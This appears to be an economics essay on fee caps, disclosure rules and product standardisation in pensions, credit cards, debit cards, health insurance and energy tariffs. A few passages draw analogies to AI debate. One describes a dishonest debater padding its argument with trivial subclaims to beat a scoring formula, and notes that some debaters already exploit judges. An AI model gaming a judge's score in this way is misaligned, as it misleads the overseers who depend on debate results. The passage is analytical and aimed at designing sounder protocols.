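In 2008 Mexico abolished the salary fee, leaving workers a single fee on the balance to compare. The average fee fell from about 1.9% of the balance in 2008 to 0.538% in 2026. These are CONSAR's figures, reported in IMCP's *La CONSAR reafirma su compromiso de resguardar el patrimonio pensionario* (2026), a notice from Mexico's institute of public accountants. CONSAR credits a 2020 reform that capped fees, although much of the fall came earlier.

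### Whether a better formula would have been enough

Going back to the 25-year index would only have reversed the firms' incentive. They would again have done best by charging on salary, which is good for people outside formal work and bad for new contributors with small balances. Any fixed pair of weights is accurate only for workers with one ratio of salary to balance. The one-year index was accurate for workers whose balance was a little under half a year's pay.

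A personal figure would avoid this problem. Each worker's statement could show, in pesos, what every firm would charge on that worker's own salary and balance. The possible remedies Duarte and Hastings mention include making personal costs easier to calculate and letting an employer or a public body choose for many workers at once.

The Mexican pension experiment by Hastings and Tejeda-Ashton, described with the disclosure forms, gives some reason to doubt that stating fees in pesos would do much by itself, since it had only a small effect on which funds people picked. The official index seems to have had a larger effect on real transfers, perhaps because it gave workers a single ready-made comparison when they switched. A peso figure calculated for each worker and shown at the same point might be both accurate and noticed, but neither study tested that.

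Even an accurate personal figure would leave captive customers exposed to higher fees. Suppose a contributor has a salary of 100,000 pesos and a balance of 50,000. If her firm cuts its salary fee by 1 percentage point and raises its balance fee by 2, she saves 1,000 pesos on one fee and pays 1,000 more on the other, so her figure does not change. A former worker with the same balance has no salary fee to save on, so he pays an extra 1,000 pesos, and he never opens the statement. Contributors with larger balances would see their figures rise, and the risk of losing them would limit how far the firm could shift its fees.

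### A score that decides a debate

A debate protocol could also reduce an argument to one number. Suppose a debater wins by having the larger share of its subclaims backed by verified quotations. A dishonest debater makes ten subclaims and can back eight of them, but its argument fails at one of the other two. Its honest opponent has backed 17 out of 20 and leads by 85% to 80%. The dishonest debater then adds ten true subclaims that hardly matter but are easy to back with quotations. Its share rises to 90% and it wins, even though its argument still fails at the same subclaim.

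The protocol could give more weight to relevant subclaims, but debaters would then target its measure of relevance, as they would any single score that decides a debate. They would probably adapt faster than the pension firms, which normally changed their fees once a year, because training reinforces any habit that raises the score. Some debaters have already learned to exploit a judge in this way.

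Debate has one protection that Mexican workers lacked, an opponent who can point out the padding. But the objection helps only if the judge can act on it or the scoring formula counts it.

A score can safely decide a debate only if the easiest ways to raise it also make the right answer more likely to win. Researchers would have to check this after training debaters against the score, because a formula that identifies good arguments before training may stop doing so once debaters adapt to it. The one-year index would have passed a similar early test for many contributors in the second half of 2005, before the firms changed their fees. If a score fails the test after training, the judge could still consult it, as long as the judge is free to overrule it.

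## Caps on fees

A fee cap lowers a price directly, so customers can benefit without reading a form or looking up an index. The usual objection is that lenders will raise other charges to compensate. Banks' lobbyists predicted this for the CARD Act of 2009, and even some economists who favoured limits on late fees worried about it.

Predictions differ on how banks would replace the revenue they lose to a fee cap. In *Credit Card Pricing*, Bar-Gill and Bubb compare two theories of why banks rely on penalty fees. In the first, the fees let banks charge more to customers who turn out to be risky, so banks whose fees are capped will look for another way to charge for risk. In the second, banks like penalty fees because customers overlook them, so banks will replace them with other charges that customers overlook. Bar-Gill and Bubb also expect some visible prices to rise if the market is competitive,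 but not necessarily if banks have market power.

### When a capped fee comes back

The formula given earlier, offset = s + (1 − s)·r, follows from how a bank chooses its annual fee. As before, p is the annual fee, h is a customer's yearly late fees and s is the share of those late fees that buyers take into account. Let c be the yearly cost of serving a customer, and let k measure market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a single seller. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2014, the bank's best annual fee satisfies

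p + h − c = k·m(p + s·h).

The left side is the profit per customer, including all late fees. On the right, m is the markup a single seller would choose, and it depends only on the price buyers notice.

Both cases of full offset follow from this equation. Under perfect competition, k is 0, so the total, p + h, must equal c. When buyers notice the whole fee, s is 1, so both sides depend only on p + h and the bank's best total stays the same. A customer can keep some of the saving only if the bank has market power and buyers overlook part of the fee. The bank then passes on a fraction r = 1/(1 − k·m′) of a cost increase, where m′ is the change in m when the noticed price rises by a dollar.

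In an invented market, a cap cuts each customer's late fees from $80 to $50 a year. Serving a customer costs $100, and 200 − x people sign up when the price they notice is x dollars.

| Market | Annual fee before and after | Total price before and after | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, buyers ignore late fees | $110, $125 | $190, $175 | 50% |
| One seller, buyers count half of them | $90, $112.50 | $170, $162.50 | 75% |
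| One seller, buyers count them in full | $70, $100 | $150, $150 | 100% |
| Four sellers, buyers ignore late fees | $56, $80 | $136, $130 | 80% |
| Perfect competition, buyers ignore late fees | $20, $50 | $100, $100 | 100% |

A low offset doesn't mean the market is healthy. The cap saves customers the most in the first row, where they also pay the highest total price. It saves them nothing under perfect competition, where they already pay the lowest price.

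With a straight-line demand curve like this one, the offset is at least 50%. A smaller offset requires banks to pass on less than half of any rise in their costs. There is some evidence that card companies do this. The economist Lawrence Ausubel found in 1991 that their interest rates hardly moved when their borrowing costs changed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore set r at about 0 for credit cards. They set s at about 0.1, partly because people in the industry believed that few customers switched cards over a late fee. These values give an offset of 10 cents for each dollar of fees removed. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the forecast an analyst could have made in 2008, but they already knew the outcome, so it is weaker evidence than a real forecast.

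The same formula gives the opposite answer for airline baggage fees. Agarwal and colleagues compared ticket prices with fuel costs over 65 quarters and found that an extra dollar of fuel per ticket raised fares by about a dollar. If r is 1, a ban on charging for the first checked bag would raise fares by the full amount, no matter how few passengers noticed the fee. The estimate is imprecise, and pass-through could be as low as 71%. Even if fares rose by the full amount, a ban would help passengers who check bags at the expense of those who don't.

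### What happened to credit-card fees

The CARD Act offers a good test because it covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which are otherwise much alike. The same departments of the same banks usually issue both, and a small-business owner guarantees the card with personal assets. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two from 2008 to 2011, using monthly records of 160 million accounts at eight large American banks. The recession affected both kinds of card, so a simple before-and-after comparison of consumer cards could have mistaken its effects for those of the law. Fees on the two had moved together before the law took effect, so small-business cards are a reasonable guide to what would have happened to consumer cards without it.

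From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for going over the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. Over-limit fees fell almost to zero, because banks still approved most over-limit transactions but without charging for them. Limits on late fees followed in August, at $25 for a first late payment and $35 for repeated lateness. Late fees dropped sharply and then partly recovered. Banks seem to have started every customer with a clean record in August, and by November they were charging $35 more often than $25. Customers did not pay late more often after the fees fell.

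Overall, fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year, or about $16 for every $1,000 borrowed. On the $744 billion that Americans then owed on credit cards, that comes to $11.9 billion a year. An earlier version of the study, described in NBER's *New Evidence on the Effects of Credit Card Regulations* (2014), estimated savings of 2.8% of balances, or $20.8 billion, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

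People with poor credit saved the most. Before the Act, borrowers with FICO credit scores below 620, on a scale of 300 to 850, paid more in fees than in interest. Accounts with scores below 660 saved $57.69 a year on average, compared with $7.59 for the rest. Over-limit fees made up more than half of the saving for accounts below 660, so the rule on consent contributed at least as much to the Act's success as the cap on late fees did.

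Agarwal and colleagues measured the offset by looking for a rise in interest on accounts with scores below 660, where banks had lost the most income. They found none. The central estimate was slightly below zero, but they could rule out only offsets above 61%. At that upper limit, the average borrower in the group would pay about $35 more interest and keep about $22 of the $57.69.

Banks did not make up the lost fee income elsewhere. Other fees did not rise measurably, income from merchants stayed flat, and spending on rewards and marketing fell little if at all. Interest charges on new accounts, which banks could set more freely, varied too much to estimate precisely, but they did not rise enough to replace the lost fees. The data showed no sign that banks cut credit limits, but were consistent with a cut of up to 26%.

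The comparison would miss any rise in interest that banks applied equally to both kinds of card. A large offset of this kind seems unlikely, because interest charges on consumer cards did not rise noticeably over the period. A more serious limitation is that the data end less than two years after the main rules took effect, which left banks little time to invent new fees. Banks might also have held back for fear of stricter laws. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because the industry's main lobby group was arguing publicly that the Act had raised interest charges.

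### The repayment box in the same law

The CARD Act also required a new disclosure box on monthly statements, so the same study could measure the effects of a disclosure and of fee limits in one market. The box shows how long it would take to clear the debt with minimum payments, and the total cost. Next to this, it shows the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months, and the total cost at that rate of payment.

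At the average interest rate of 16.5%, someone who owes $1,000 and pays $20 a month, a typical initial minimum, would need almost seven years to repay it. The box would show that paying about $37 a month clears the debt in 36 months. Before the law, 5.3% of accounts with a balance were paying at roughly the 36-month rate. The box raised this share by 0.4 percentage points overall, and by about 0.8 points among accounts with balances above $1,000.

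The savings from this are unclear, because some of the people who moved to the 36-month payment may have been paying more before. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit by assuming that all of them would otherwise have paid nothing. On that assumption, each would save about $24 a year in interest, for a national total of $57 million. The fee rules saved about 200 times as much.

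The box may have been harder to make work, since it could save customers money only if they changed a monthly habit. It was also easy to miss, because many people who banked online would have seen it only if they opened a PDF of their statement. A fee limit helped even people who never looked at their statements, because the bank charged them less.

### Who gained and lost from limits on interest rates

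The CARD Act also restricted when a bank could raise a customer's interest rate. *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson, 2025) reports that before these restrictions took effect, about half of the accounts used for borrowing had at least one discretionary rate increase a year, and almost none did afterwards.

Banks had raised rates partly because some customers had become riskier. Before the Act, a 10-point drop in a customer's credit score added about 0.3 percentage points to their interest rate. Afterwards it added only 0.07 percentage points, although a 10-point difference in credit score when a customer opened an account still changed the rate by 0.26 percentage points.

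But risk was only part of the reason. A customer who went over the limit or paid a few days late also showed the bank that they might not be very sensitive to price. Among customers with good credit who paid less than 30 days late, the median cost of borrowing, including fees, rose by 15.5 percentage points the following month. These customers defaulted more often than others, yet the banks earned a return of 10.7% on them over the next year, compared with 9.8% on ordinary accounts.

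Once banks could no longer adjust rates in this way, they had to set a long-term price before they knew how a customer would behave. To see who gained, Nelson built a model of the market from data collected before the Act and applied the new restrictions to it. Prices fell for risky borrowers and for those who paid little attention to price. They rose for some of the safest people with low credit scores, who now paid about the same as riskier people with the same score. More than 30% of the safest borrowers with scores below 660 faced prices higher than they were willing to pay.

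Even so, the average price borrowers actually paid fell at every credit score. Nelson puts the one-time gain at about $600 per person for those with scores below 660 and more than $1,000 for the rest. Some of this money came from bank profits. The restrictions also worked as insurance, because customers whose finances worsened could keep the interest rate they already had.

These gains depended on high markups. Before the Act, markups exceeded 40% for a typical borrower with a credit score below 660. If markups had been lower, banks would have had less profit to give up, and the gains would have shrunk or turned into losses. This agrees with the fee-cap formula.

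Nelson's results depend on modelling assumptions, including that each bank offers one contract to everyone with the same credit score when they open an account. But they suggest why a good average can hide losses. Agarwal and colleagues found no fall in the number of new accounts, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one.

Mailed card offers provide separate evidence of how willing banks were to lend. Nelson cites a 2017 study by Han, Keys and Li that compared them with mailed offers for other financial products and concluded that the Act had partly reduced the supply of cards to people with poor credit. The Cato Institute's *Does Price Regulation Affect Competition?* summarises research that also uses mailed card offers to study whether price limits weaken competition among card companies. If they do, a low offset would be less reassuring, because weaker competition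 can reduce the offset while raising the total price, as the invented market showed.

### The cap on debit-card fees

When someone pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays an *interchange fee* to the customer's bank and passes the cost on to the shop. In 2010, Congress passed the Durbin amendment, which told the Federal Reserve to limit these fees. The Electronic Payments Coalition's *Out of Balance* (2023) reports that since October 2011, banks with more than $10 billion in assets have been limited to a base fee of 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. That comes to 23 cents on a $40 sale. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *How Proposed Interchange Fee Caps Will Affect Consumer Costs*, the cap reduced the fees it covered by more than 40%.

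Unlike a late fee, an interchange fee doesn't appear on the customer's bill. Customers benefit from the cap only if shops lower their prices by more than banks raise their account fees. For example, if the cap moves $100 from banks to shops and banks recover $30 of it from account holders, households as a whole gain only if shops pass on more than $30.

Many people in the industry expected banks to raise account fees to make up for the lost income. Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2014) tested this in *Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation* by comparing banks before and after the cap. Their estimate, as reported by Agarwal and colleagues, was that banks recovered only about 30% of the lost revenue. Some later estimates are higher. In November 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the average fee by a further 23%. According to one projection, banks would lose $3 billion a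 year under that proposal and recover $1.3 billion to $2 billion of it (43% to 67%) through account fees.

Banks recovered the money by offering fewer free accounts and raising the balance customers needed to avoid a monthly charge. These changes can fall hardest on people with little money. They also make accounts harder to compare, since the cost now depends on the customer's balance.

The evidence on shop prices is disputed, often by people with a stake in the answer. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation* (2025) concludes that shops did not pass their savings on. One reason it gives is that the cap saved them nothing on small purchases. The maximum fee on a $5 sale is about 21 cents, more than 4% of the price. Rosenkoetter (2026), who works for the American Bankers Association, cites that report to argue against a similar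 cap for credit cards.

*Swipe Fees*, from Senator Dick Durbin's office, argues that debit cards remain profitable for the large banks because a transaction costs them only 4.2 cents on average. It adds that banks outside the cap receive an average of 43 cents per transaction. These figures suggest that banks could afford the cap, but they do not show that shoppers paid less.

### The $8 late fee and the 10% interest cap

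In March 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have cut the usual limit on late fees at large card companies to $8. By then, inflation adjustments had raised the limits to $30 for a first late payment and $41 for a repeat. A federal court in Texas suspended the rule before it took effect. In April 2025 the court struck it down at the request of both the industry and the CFPB, which was under new leadership. As a result, nobody knows whether banks would have offset such a deep cut.

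More recent proposals would cap credit-card interest. In February 2025 Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cap it at 10%, and in January 2026 President Trump called for a one-year cap at the same level.

A cap on the main price, unlike a cap on a late fee, may lead banks to stop lending to some people altogether. Between April 2008 and January 2010, accounts with credit scores below 620 cost the banks in Agarwal and colleagues' data about 38% of balances a year, mostly in unpaid debts. If interest had been capped at 10%, the banks would have received only 21%, including fees at the 9% these customers paid after the CARD Act and about 2% from merchants. Losses would normally be lower than in those recession years, but with a gap that large, many of these customers would probably lose access to credit cards.

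### Why the results differ

The CARD Act restricted late and over-limit fees. It also banned fees for not using a card and limited interest increases on existing balances, which were some of the easiest ways for a bank to recover lost income. The debit cap, by contrast, didn't restrict account fees, and banks raised them. A limit on the length of a debater's argument likewise leaves other parts of the argument unrestricted, such as its wording.

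Closing off these alternatives cannot explain the whole difference, because banks could still have charged new card customers more interest but did not do so to any great extent. Weak competition probably mattered too. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that card companies passed on almost none of a change in their costs, while airlines passed on nearly all of it. In the debit market, account holders never saw the capped fee, so the banks' loss of that income was like a rise in the cost of serving those customers. Recovering 30% of it therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.3 in the formula.

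The debit cap also exempted smaller banks. A large bank that raised its account fees risked losing customers to a small one that still collected the higher interchange fee. This risk may have limited the increases in account fees, and a cap on all banks could have led to larger ones.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimated whether card customers paid less on average, while Nelson also examined which customers paid more or stopped borrowing. Kay and colleagues measured how much income banks recovered, which doesn't show whether shoppers gained. Their 30% estimate for debit cards is well within the range that Agarwal and colleagues could not rule out for credit cards, so the offsets in the two markets may have been closer than the central estimates.

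## Standard products and limits on the number of offers

A fee cap changes one number in an offer. A regulator can also fix some of the product's features (product standardisation) or restrict how many versions each seller may sell (a menu limit). These two rules can have opposite effects on the number of choices. When Massachusetts standardised the plans on its public health-insurance exchange in 2010, it allowed only seven benefit designs, but six insurers could now sell all seven, and the total number of plans went up. A menu limit reduces the number of offers but, on its own, lets each seller design offers unlike any other seller's.

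### Standards that buyers enforce themselves

Sellers sometimes make their offers easy to compare even when no law requires it. In *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, Gaudeul and Sugden (2009) call a way of stating prices a *common standard* if several sellers share it and buyers can use it to compare their offers. Most mid-range hotels, for example, charge for minibar drinks but not for coffee made in the room, so a guest can compare room rates without checking what each hotel includes.

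Gaudeul and Sugden imagine a driver who comes off a ferry at Dover and sees three petrol stations. Station A charges £1.05 per litre, B charges £4.75 per gallon, and C charges £4.76 per gallon. The driver can't convert gallons to litres but can see that B is cheaper than C. Choosing B on that basis alone is sensible. If the three stations drew their prices at random from the same range, B's price is the lower of two draws, while A's is a single draw. With prices spread evenly between £1.00 and £1.10 per litre, a single draw averages £1.05 and the lower of two averages about £1.03. (B is in fact the cheapest here, at about £1.04 per litre.)

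If enough drivers choose this way, a station that posts its price in an unusual unit loses customers even when the price is good. Stations that share a unit have to compete on price because drivers can easily see which is cheaper. The shared unit becomes a sign of good value, which gives drivers another reason to distrust a station that doesn't use it. Gaudeul and Sugden show that a market can settle into this pattern, in which sellers keep to the standard and charge competitive prices. Some buyers in Fehr and Wu's laboratory market seem to have behaved similarly when they learned to avoid complicated offers.

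The pattern may not start on its own. On Pricewatch, a comparison site for computer parts, some sellers listed a memory module at $1 and added $40 for shipping. In response, Pricewatch set maximum shipping charges, added a column for each seller's shipping charge, and warned users about sellers who left it blank. Many sellers then charged the maximum, so users could compare those sellers on the price of the part alone.

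Debate judges could enforce a standard layout too, by distrusting arguments that depart from it. But a dishonest debater can follow the layout and still hide the flaw in its argument, whereas a petrol station that uses the common unit makes its price easy to compare with its rivals'.

### Reading less and comparing more

A buyer with limited time can study one offer in full or browse several without reading the fine print. Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi's *Browsing versus Studying* (2021) argues that regulating the fine print makes browsing safe, and that browsing forces sellers to compete.

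In an invented example of their model, a phone contract costs a firm $60 to provide and is worth $100 to each customer. Every firm sets a visible price and adds extra charges in the small print. A customer sees one firm's visible price automatically, then has time either to study that firm's small print or to look up a rival's visible price.

Suppose every firm charges $80 plus $20 in extras. One firm cuts its visible price to $69, hoping to attract customers. Someone only browsing can't tell whether the firm has also raised its extras to $31, so the cut gives them no reason to choose it. Anyone who buys must first study the small print to avoid being overcharged, which leaves no time to look at a rival. Each firm can therefore charge a total of $100, however many rivals it has.

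Now suppose that a regulator caps the extras at $30, which is above the $20 that firms currently charge. A visible price of $69 then guarantees a total of $99 or less, so customers can browse safely. Firms undercut each other until the visible price reaches $30, and they raise their extras to the $30 limit because customers no longer check them. The extras have gone up by half, but the total has fallen from $100 to $60, which is what the contract costs to provide.

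A cap on the total price doesn't have this effect. If the regulator caps the total at $90, every firm charges $90, because firms can still cancel any cut in the visible price by raising the extras. To bring the total down to $60 with this kind of cap, the regulator would have to know the firms' costs and change the cap whenever those costs changed. A regulator that caps the extras doesn't need to know the firms' costs.

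Heidhues and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect a very high cap to work. For example, if firms can't set a visible price below zero, a $70 cap on extras leads to a total price of $70. The cap also has to be strict when the hidden feature harms customers more than it benefits the firm, as with an unsafe part.

Suppose that every dollar a firm saves by cutting corners costs the customer $2. Each customer fully understands one trusted firm's offer but sees only the prices of the others, some of which cut corners as far as the law allows. If the law limits these savings to $30 per product, competition drives the price of an inferior product down to $30. The customer also suffers $60 of harm, so the product costs them $90 in total, and the trusted firm can charge the same. If the limit is $10, the trusted firm can charge only $70. A limit of $40 or more gives no protection, because the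 trusted firm can charge the full $100.

The same reasoning supports requiring every firm to offer a plain version with no extra charges. In another version of the model, some customers can avoid the extras, but only if they have read the contract. If firms may add extras only with the customer's consent, those customers can refuse them without reading the contract and spend their time comparing visible prices. Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi (2025), in *Consumer Protection in Economies with Limited Attention*, extend the argument to an economy with many markets, where limiting the harm a purchase can do reduces the attention buyers need to give it.

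The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people who study offers more closely browse fewer of them. Heidhues and colleagues found no direct evidence of this and infer it from studies in which people looked at a few options and then abruptly stopped, which suggests that each further comparison takes more effort than the last.

A debate judge who is short of time could similarly read one argument closely or compare the outlines of both. Comparing outlines is safe only if the details can't overturn them. A regulator can limit an extra charge because it is a sum of money in a contract, but in an obfuscated argument a single false subclaim can make the conclusion false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can withstand obfuscated arguments, but their proof covers only claims that survive small errors in their subclaims. A debate protocol can't give that property to a question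 that lacks it.

### Seven health plans in Massachusetts

The clearest test of product standardisation comes from the Massachusetts health insurance exchange, a website where people without coverage from an employer could buy their own. In *How Product Standardization Affects Choice*, Ericson and Starc (2013) studied the part of the exchange for people with incomes above three times the poverty line, who received no subsidy.

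In late 2009, six insurers offered 25 plans on the exchange. The exchange grouped the plans into bronze, silver and gold tiers according to how much of a typical person's medical costs they covered, but insurers could otherwise set the details largely as they chose. One plan might charge the patient 20% of a hospital bill and another $500 per admission. The flat fee is cheaper for any bill above $2,500, so a buyer had to guess the size of future bills to judge which plan was better.

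From 2010, insurers had to use one of seven designs: one gold, three silver and three bronze. Plans with the same design charged patients in the same way, whichever insurer sold them. Insurers could still set their own premiums and choose which doctors and hospitals to include. On the website, which had listed all the plans in order of premium, people now chose a design first and then an insurer.

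Ericson and Starc compared people who bought their first plan in the two months before the change with those who bought in the two months after it. The groups were similar in age, and there was no comparable shift in the same months a year earlier.

| | November–December 2009 | January–February 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who chose a high-deductible plan | 54% | 29% |
| Average share of medical costs covered | 78% | 83% |
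| Market share of Neighborhood Health Plan | 38.7% | 49.3% |
| Market share of Fallon | 21.1% | 7.6% |

Under a high-deductible plan, the patient pays at least the first $1,200 or so of medical bills each year. As people moved away from these plans, buyers' average expected out-of-pocket cost fell by $259 a year.

Some of this happened because insurers offered new plans. Neighborhood Health Plan, for example, now had an inexpensive bronze plan with a low deductible. Buyers also judged plans differently. In Ericson and Starc's main models, they gave a plan's tier and deductible at least twice as much weight as before, relative to its other features. If buyers had kept their old weights, Neighborhood's market share would have risen to an estimated 72%. With the new weights and no change in premiums, the estimate was 48%.

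Ericson and Starc estimate that the change was worth $23 to $26 a month to each buyer, or 6% to 7% of premiums. Counting every plan on the enlarged menu raises the estimate to between $41 and $46. Insurers took back part of the gain by changing their premiums.

Ericson and Starc inferred these benefits from people's choices, so if the new website led people to buy more cover than they needed, the main estimate would count that as a gain. When they instead inferred preferences from buyers' earlier choices, they still found a gain, though of a different size. They had no data on medical costs, so they could not tell whether sicker people had moved into particular plans, which might raise premiums later.

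An online experiment by Ericson and Starc helps to separate the effect of the new plans from that of the new website. People from northeastern states chose among hypothetical plans, using the old menu and layout, the new menu and layout, or the new menu with the old layout. Changing both the menu and the layout cut the share who chose high-deductible plans by 16 percentage points and raised Neighborhood's share by 17 points, much as on the real exchange. When people saw the new plans in the old layout, a long list, more of them picked either gold or high-deductible plans. Ericson and Starc suggest that people find it hard to tell plans apart in a long list and tend to choose from one end of it. The new website asked people to choose a design first, which was possible only because the designs were standard.

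Heidhues and colleagues cite the Massachusetts reform as support for their theory because buyers became more sensitive to plans' financial features. But in the theory, competition increases because buyers compare visible prices, and Ericson and Starc found little sign that buyers had become more sensitive to premiums. They did find some evidence, in one model, that buyers now saw plans in the same tier as closer substitutes. The reform therefore supports the idea that standard products change how people compare offers, but it is weak evidence that they make sellers cut prices.

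The Massachusetts result also depended on which designs the regulator chose. Ericson and Starc calculate that buyers would have been worse off at 2010 premiums if the regulator had allowed each insurer only one plan per tier, mainly because buyers needed bronze plans both with and without a high deductible.

### Identical policies at different prices

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, leaves patients to pay some of their medical bills. Nearly 30% of Americans in that age group buy private *Medigap* insurance to help with these costs. Regulations in 1992 standardised all Medigap policies, so a given plan has the same benefits whichever insurer sells it.

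Maestas, Schroeder and Goldman (2009), in *Price Variation in Markets with Homogeneous Goods*, found that prices for identical insurance policies varied widely, even after they allowed for differences between the insurers. If buyers could easily compare prices, no insurer could charge much more than its rivals for the same policy. They explained the variation with a model in which buyers differ in their search costs, the time and trouble it takes to find another price. In this model, wider price variation implies higher search costs, which they estimated at $72 on average.

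Suppose half of insurers charge $1,500 for a policy and half charge $1,700. A buyer with a $1,700 quote has an even chance of saving $200 by asking one more insurer, so the expected saving is $100. Asking is worthwhile if the buyer values the time and effort of asking at $72, but a buyer who values them at $120 will accept the higher price. The $72 average is inferred from the prices, so it is only as reliable as the model.

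Insurance agents sell the great majority of these policies. Maestas and colleagues argue that older buyers rely on agents because the choice is overwhelming and a mistake can be expensive to correct. They also argue that agents do not necessarily direct buyers to the best policies. Standardizing the product does not change an agent's incentives. Some of the price differences may also reflect preferences for particular insurers. Starc found that Medigap buyers cared about the brand even though the benefits were identical.

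This evidence does not show that the 1992 rules failed, because it does not compare prices before and after them. When Ericson and Starc reviewed the research in 2013, they knew of no study that had tested whether the rules increased price competition. Interviews with people who ran the programme suggested that the rules had reduced confusion. Medigap does show that identical products can sell at very different prices for years. Buyers in Massachusetts had an advantage because one website showed them every insurer's premium for the same design.

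### When a shorter menu helps

A limit on the number of offers could help buyers by sparing them the effort of sorting through too many, or by removing bad offers they might choose by mistake. These two effects are easy to confuse.

Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets*, studied the health plans that school district employees in Oregon chose. People with more plans to choose from ended up in worse ones, because the longer menus contained worse plans on average and people did not avoid the bad plans well enough to make up for it. The longer menus did not make people choose less carefully.

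The British mobile phone market is a similar cautionary example. Nicolle, Genakos and Kretschmer (2021), in *Strategic confusopoly*, tracked nearly every mobile tariff sold in the United Kingdom between January 2010 and September 2012. Many were *dominated*, meaning that the same company sold a better alternative with the same features. At first, the companies' products grew more alike, which would normally lower prices, but the number of dominated tariffs and average prices both rose sharply. Later, the smallest operator and the regulator pressed the companies to remove many of these tariffs. They did, and prices fell steadily. Nicolle and colleagues call their evidence suggestive because they can't show that the dominated tariffs caused the higher prices.

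Both studies suggest that a shorter menu helps customers when the bad offers are removed. But a rule that only limits the number of offers lets the seller choose which ones to remove, and a dominated tariff that customers buy by mistake may be among the seller's most profitable.

### Britain's four-tariff rule

By 1999 every household in Great Britain could choose its gas and electricity supplier. The energy is the same whoever sells it, but bills differed a great deal. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in *Energy market investigation* (2016) that between 2012 and mid-2015 some groups of customers at the six largest suppliers could have saved more than 20% of their bill by switching. About 70% of the six suppliers' customers were on the standard variable tariff, which has no end date. They paid about 11% more per unit of electricity and 15%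 more per unit of gas than customers on other tariffs.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, blamed complicated tariffs, poor information and low trust for customers' reluctance to switch. It began its Retail Market Review in late 2010 and introduced the resulting rules between August 2013 and July 2014. *Appendix 8.2*, a paper from the CMA's investigation, describes the rules and examines their effects.

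The rules standardised tariffs and limited their number. Every tariff had to consist of a standing charge, which the customer pays however little energy they use, and a single price per unit, which could vary by time of day. A supplier could offer no more than four tariffs for each combination of fuel, region and meter type. It could give only two kinds of cash discount, one for buying both fuels and one for managing the account online.

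The package also included disclosure rules, which required suppliers to put a standard label on each tariff, quote the tariff comparison rate, estimate each customer's yearly cost, and tell customers about the cheapest tariff they offered. Because these changes all came within a year, the evidence can't isolate the effect of the four-tariff rule.

Even with a limit of four tariffs per supplier, customers could face a long list. By 2016, 34 companies sold both gas and electricity to households, so they could offer 136 tariffs for each fuel, not counting different ways to pay. The economist Stephen Littlechild pointed out that customers in each region could still choose among 480 tariffs. Utility Warehouse, a smaller supplier, thought the number hardly mattered, because most people who switched used a price comparison website and looked only at the first page of results.

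### What customers noticed

Ofgem commissioned a survey of 6,151 customers in March and April 2014 and another of 5,934 customers a year later. The answers barely changed.

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched supplier in the past year | 14% | 13% |
| Changed tariff with the same supplier in the past year | 16% | 17% |
| Thought there was too much choice | 32% | 30% |
| Found tariffs easy to compare | 37% | 38% |
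| Found tariffs difficult to compare | 39% | 36% |
| Found the information easy to understand (recent switchers and comparers) | 70% | 73% |

No answer in the CMA's comparison changed by more than three percentage points. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a change of one or two points. The fall in the share of respondents who found comparing tariffs difficult may be real, but it is small for a reform that redesigned every tariff on sale.

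The message about cheaper tariffs had slightly more effect. In the 2015 survey, 34% of customers remembered seeing a message about how they could save money, and a quarter of those had changed tariff because of it. That is about 8% or 9% of all customers, if they remembered correctly. Some smaller suppliers thought the message was useful but said a company could weaken it by sending bills less often.

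The survey is a poor test of the rules, however, because some of them were already in force when the first interviews took place, so the 2014 answers are not a true baseline. Suppliers had also begun to simplify years earlier. SSE cut its tariffs from 68 to four in 2012, and British Gas's owner, Centrica, went from about 12 in 2011 to six before the rules arrived. The comparison would miss any improvement that followed those cuts. But 39% of customers still found tariffs difficult to compare in 2014, which would be surprising if simplification had made a large difference.

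The British survey questions also measured activity and opinion, not whether people chose well. The economist Catherine Waddams told the CMA that simpler tariffs might improve the quality of decisions even if they did little to increase switching. The Massachusetts study found such an effect, but the British surveys could not have detected one.

Complexity may not have been the main obstacle. Littlechild noted that in another Ofgem survey, none of the people who had not switched gave complexity as a reason. He and Waddams both thought that people switch mainly when they expect to save a lot. Fear may matter too, and a limit on the number of tariffs does not address it. Heidhues and colleagues cite a 2018 Ofgem report in which 65% of consumers considered it risky to switch electricity supplier, for reasons that included double billing and unexpected costs.

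### The tariffs that disappeared

Suppliers kept the tariffs with the widest appeal and dropped many of the rest. Five of the six largest suppliers removed tariffs for customers who wanted to support renewable energy. E.ON's had only about 3,000 accounts, so it was hard to justify making it one of the four tariffs the company was allowed. Suppliers also dropped some tariffs with more customers. E.ON withdrew StayWarm, which had about 198,000 accounts and charged customers over 60 a fixed amount for the year, even if a cold winter made them use more gas.

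Households that used little energy lost out because of the ban on complex prices. Some suppliers had sold tariffs without a standing charge, with a higher price for the first units and a lower price for the rest. Here is how such a tariff might compare with one the rules allowed:

| Electricity used in a year | Allowed: £90 standing charge, then 12p per unit | Banned: no standing charge, 24p for the first 750 units, then 12p |
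|---|---|---|
| 300 units | £126 | £72 |
| 750 units | £180 | £180 |
| 3,000 units | £450 | £450 |

In this invented case, ordinary customers pay the same on both tariffs, and only those who use very little lose out when the second tariff ends. A supplier could still set the standing charge at zero, but it would have to charge the same price for every unit. SSE decided such a tariff was no longer worth selling and moved most of the customers on its old tariff to one with a standing charge.

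The ban on other discounts also ended discounts for paying on time, which had been worth £30 a year to British Gas customers who bought both gas and electricity. Suppliers said that people who pay on time cost less to serve, so this discount had reflected a real saving.

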